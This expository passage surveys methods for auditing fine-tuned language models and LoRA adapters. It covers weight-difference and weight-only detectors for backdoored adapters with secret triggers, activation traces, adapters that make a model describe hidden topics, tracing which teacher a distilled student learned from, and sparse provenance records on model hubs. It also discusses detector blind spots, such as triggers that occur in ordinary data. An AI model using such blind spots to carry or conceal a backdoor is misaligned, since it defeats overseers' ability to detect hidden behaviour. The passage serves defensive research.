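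In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the tuned model's and take the singular value decomposition of the difference. From each layer they keep the 20 strongest output directions of the two matrices that write the attention and feedforward outputs back into the model's activations. They then run ordinary conversations through the tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag a later prompt if, at any token, the similarity to any direction falls outside the range recorded for it.

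A harmless prompt can also cause a false alarm by setting a new high or low on some direction. If it is drawn from the same mix as n − 1 earlier prompts, the chance of this is at most 2/n for any one direction and at most 2t/n across t directions. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% would take about 256,000 prompts. In practice, the rate stayed below 1% on every model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a secret trigger switches on.

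Five of these backdoored models used LoRA. The method caught every triggered reply in four of them but only 66.7% in the fifth, below the paper's overall claim of 93% to 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, and report better results with different triggers. If they are right, an inherited style would be harder to detect, because a style also shows up in ordinary conversations and the normal range would expand to include it.

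Their method for open-ended auditing suits style better. They took a million conversations and had a language model summarise the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each direction. Emoji came up in 26 of the summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. When tested, Qwen used emoji in 50% of replies where they would be appropriate, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. These were the developers' own instruction-tuned models, not adapters. The method can also miss topics that are in the training data. None of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics, although political content made up about 2% to 4% of a sample of its fine-tuning data.

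LoRA adapters commonly change only the attention's query and value matrices. Such an adapter does not alter either of the matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, so anyone inspecting it would have to decompose the query and value matrices instead.

Researchers can also screen an adapter for backdoors without running any model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five numbers for each of the four attention updates in one layer. These describe the update's size, how much of it lies along its strongest direction, and how unevenly its entries are distributed. They trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models. It correctly classified all of another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per base model.

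Those results come from favourable conditions. The researchers made all the adapters themselves, used the same two kinds of trigger in training and testing, and assumed the attacker wouldn't try to evade the classifier. Zero false alarms in 50 clean adapters is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%, which would mean 600 false alarms in a hub with 10,000 clean adapters. An accidental change in tone or refusals may not leave this kind of mark.

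### Traces in activations, and models that describe themselves

The consistent change an adapter makes to a model's activations can reveal what the adapter learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a model 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into related words, and also added them to the model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the averages translated into words such as "culinary", and adding them made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

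They then had GPT-5 work out what 33 narrowly fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad aim for 91% of them when it had the activation results and could ask each model five questions, but for only 39% when it could ask 50 questions and had no activation results. One of the 33 was a Qwen model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, and GPT-5 recognised this without asking the model anything. The method can therefore detect at least one trait that passed through unrelated data.

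Broader training hides the traces, and ordinary chat training left few or none. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training, although the models had still learned much of the false information. A developer who mixes datasets for good reasons could accidentally hide an inherited trait from this test.

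Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe its own changes. They created 4,760 rank-1 LoRA adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic only when a prompt contained a secret code. They then trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these. Adding it to a model that already carries one of the others makes the model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

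On the 100 adapters held back for testing, the answers for two 4-billion-parameter models scored 4.76 and 4.82 out of 5. Without the extra adapter, direct questioning scored barely above the minimum of 1. The extra adapter also worked on LoRA updates of higher rank. But a version trained to name the secret codes got none of 100 right on any of five models, and an adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for describing models trained on news stories. The method therefore suits cases where the type of change is already known. *Imprint Reader* (2026) also aims to use weight updates to describe factual and behavioural changes in words.

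| Method | What it needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Both models' weights and ordinary conversations | 66.7% to 100% of triggered replies in LoRA models | 0.20% to 0.42% of ordinary conversations |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter weights and 500 labelled adapters for the same base | 50 of 50 backdoored adapters for each base | 0 of 50 for each base |
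| Minder and colleagues | Both models' activations and a chance to question them | Broad aim of 91% of 33 models | No clean models among the 33 |
| Goel and colleagues | The tuned model's weights and thousands of labelled adapters for the same base | Hidden topics, scoring about 4.8 out of 5, but no triggers | No clean adapters among the 100 |

The missing false-alarm rates matter because most adapters on a hub probably have no hidden topic. A tool that names a hidden topic for every adapter would do well in these tests but be useless for screening.

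Asking a model good questions can also work better than reading its internals. In *AuditBench* (2026), where AI agents look for hidden behaviours, the most successful tools only talked to the model. Tools that read the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but on another group, agents using 9 of the 12 tools did worse than an agent with no extra tool. *Pando* (2026) recommends comparing every such tool with plain questioning on the same budget. Researchers planted the behaviours in nearly all of these tests, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

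### Tracing a student's teacher

The test above works only if the team knows the source. Someone who downloads a finished student may not know which model taught it, and the student's text contains only weak clues.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five teachers and tried to match each student's writing to its teacher. Comparing the words directly worked little better than guessing. They got better results by labelling each word with its part of speech and training a classifier on common four-word patterns, such as determiner-adjective-noun-preposition. The classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. This method needs only text, but the true teacher has to be among the candidates, and later training could blur the patterns.

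Token probabilities give a much stronger signal. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For each candidate teacher's text, they calculate

score = mean log P(token | student) − mean log P(token | earlier checkpoint)

Suppose the student's mean log-probability is −1.2 on teacher A's text and −0.9 on teacher B's, so B's text looks more familiar. If the earlier checkpoint's means were −1.6 and −1.0, the scores are the increases, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Training made A's text much easier to predict, while B's was already easy before training, so A is the likelier teacher.

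In controlled tests, this method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. It also picked the right teacher out of ten for seven released models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Without the earlier checkpoint, the student's probabilities never identified the teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. In one experiment, as few as 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. But when the researchers compared only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, accuracy on the released models fell from 100% to zero. This is a serious limit because many commercial models hide their reasoning.

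Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder than picking the best match. With new students but familiar teachers, the method was right in 63 of 76 cases and never wrongly identified a model as the teacher. With unfamiliar teachers, it was right in 46 of 76 cases and wrongly identified a model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. It also confirmed Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher for only one of its seven students.

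Both studies used complete released models as teachers. The homework team would need to distinguish Llama from the same Llama with a maths adapter, which could be much harder because the two are so similar. Identifying the teacher also doesn't show that it passed on a particular trait, so the team would still need the comparison with a control student.

### What adapter records would need to include

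Much of this detective work would be unnecessary if people who share adapters recorded how they made them. To let someone else repeat the test, a record would need to include:

- the exact version of the base model, so that the user can measure the right reference level;
- the precision of the base during training, such as 4-bit or 16-bit;
- the chat format and system prompt used in training;
- the source of the training data, including any model that wrote it and that model's own adapters and system prompt;
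- for a merge, every parent model or adapter, the merging method and the coefficients.

Results for the adapter alone on a few common traits, such as refusals of harmful and harmless requests, would help too.

Most public model repositories don't name a base model or training dataset. Hugging Face, the largest host, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its tags can link fine-tuned models, adapters, quantised copies and merges to their parents, but *modelDNA* (2026) points out that naming a base model is optional and nobody checks it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. *TensorDex* (2026) found family information for 25.8% of 2.75 million repositories in March 2026. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. These surveys include models trained from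 scratch, which have no parent to name, so some of the blanks are legitimate.

Written documentation has become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that 42.8% of models in October 2022 had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. But half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the cards of child models, which include adapters and merges, tended to be shorter and more formulaic than their parents' cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated ingredient lists for nearly 98,000 models and found that their model-card information was only 19.5% complete on average.

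None of these counts covers precision, chat format or which model wrote the training data. A completed field can also be wrong, since people copy descriptions from other repositories. The base-model mismatches in the audit by Aharon and colleagues show how often this could matter for adapters.

Tools such as *modelDNA* can fill some gaps in the record by comparing models' weights, because traces of a parent model often survive fine-tuning, merging and quantisation. But a student may share no weights with its teacher, so if there is no record of which model generated the student's training data, comparing weights can't supply it.
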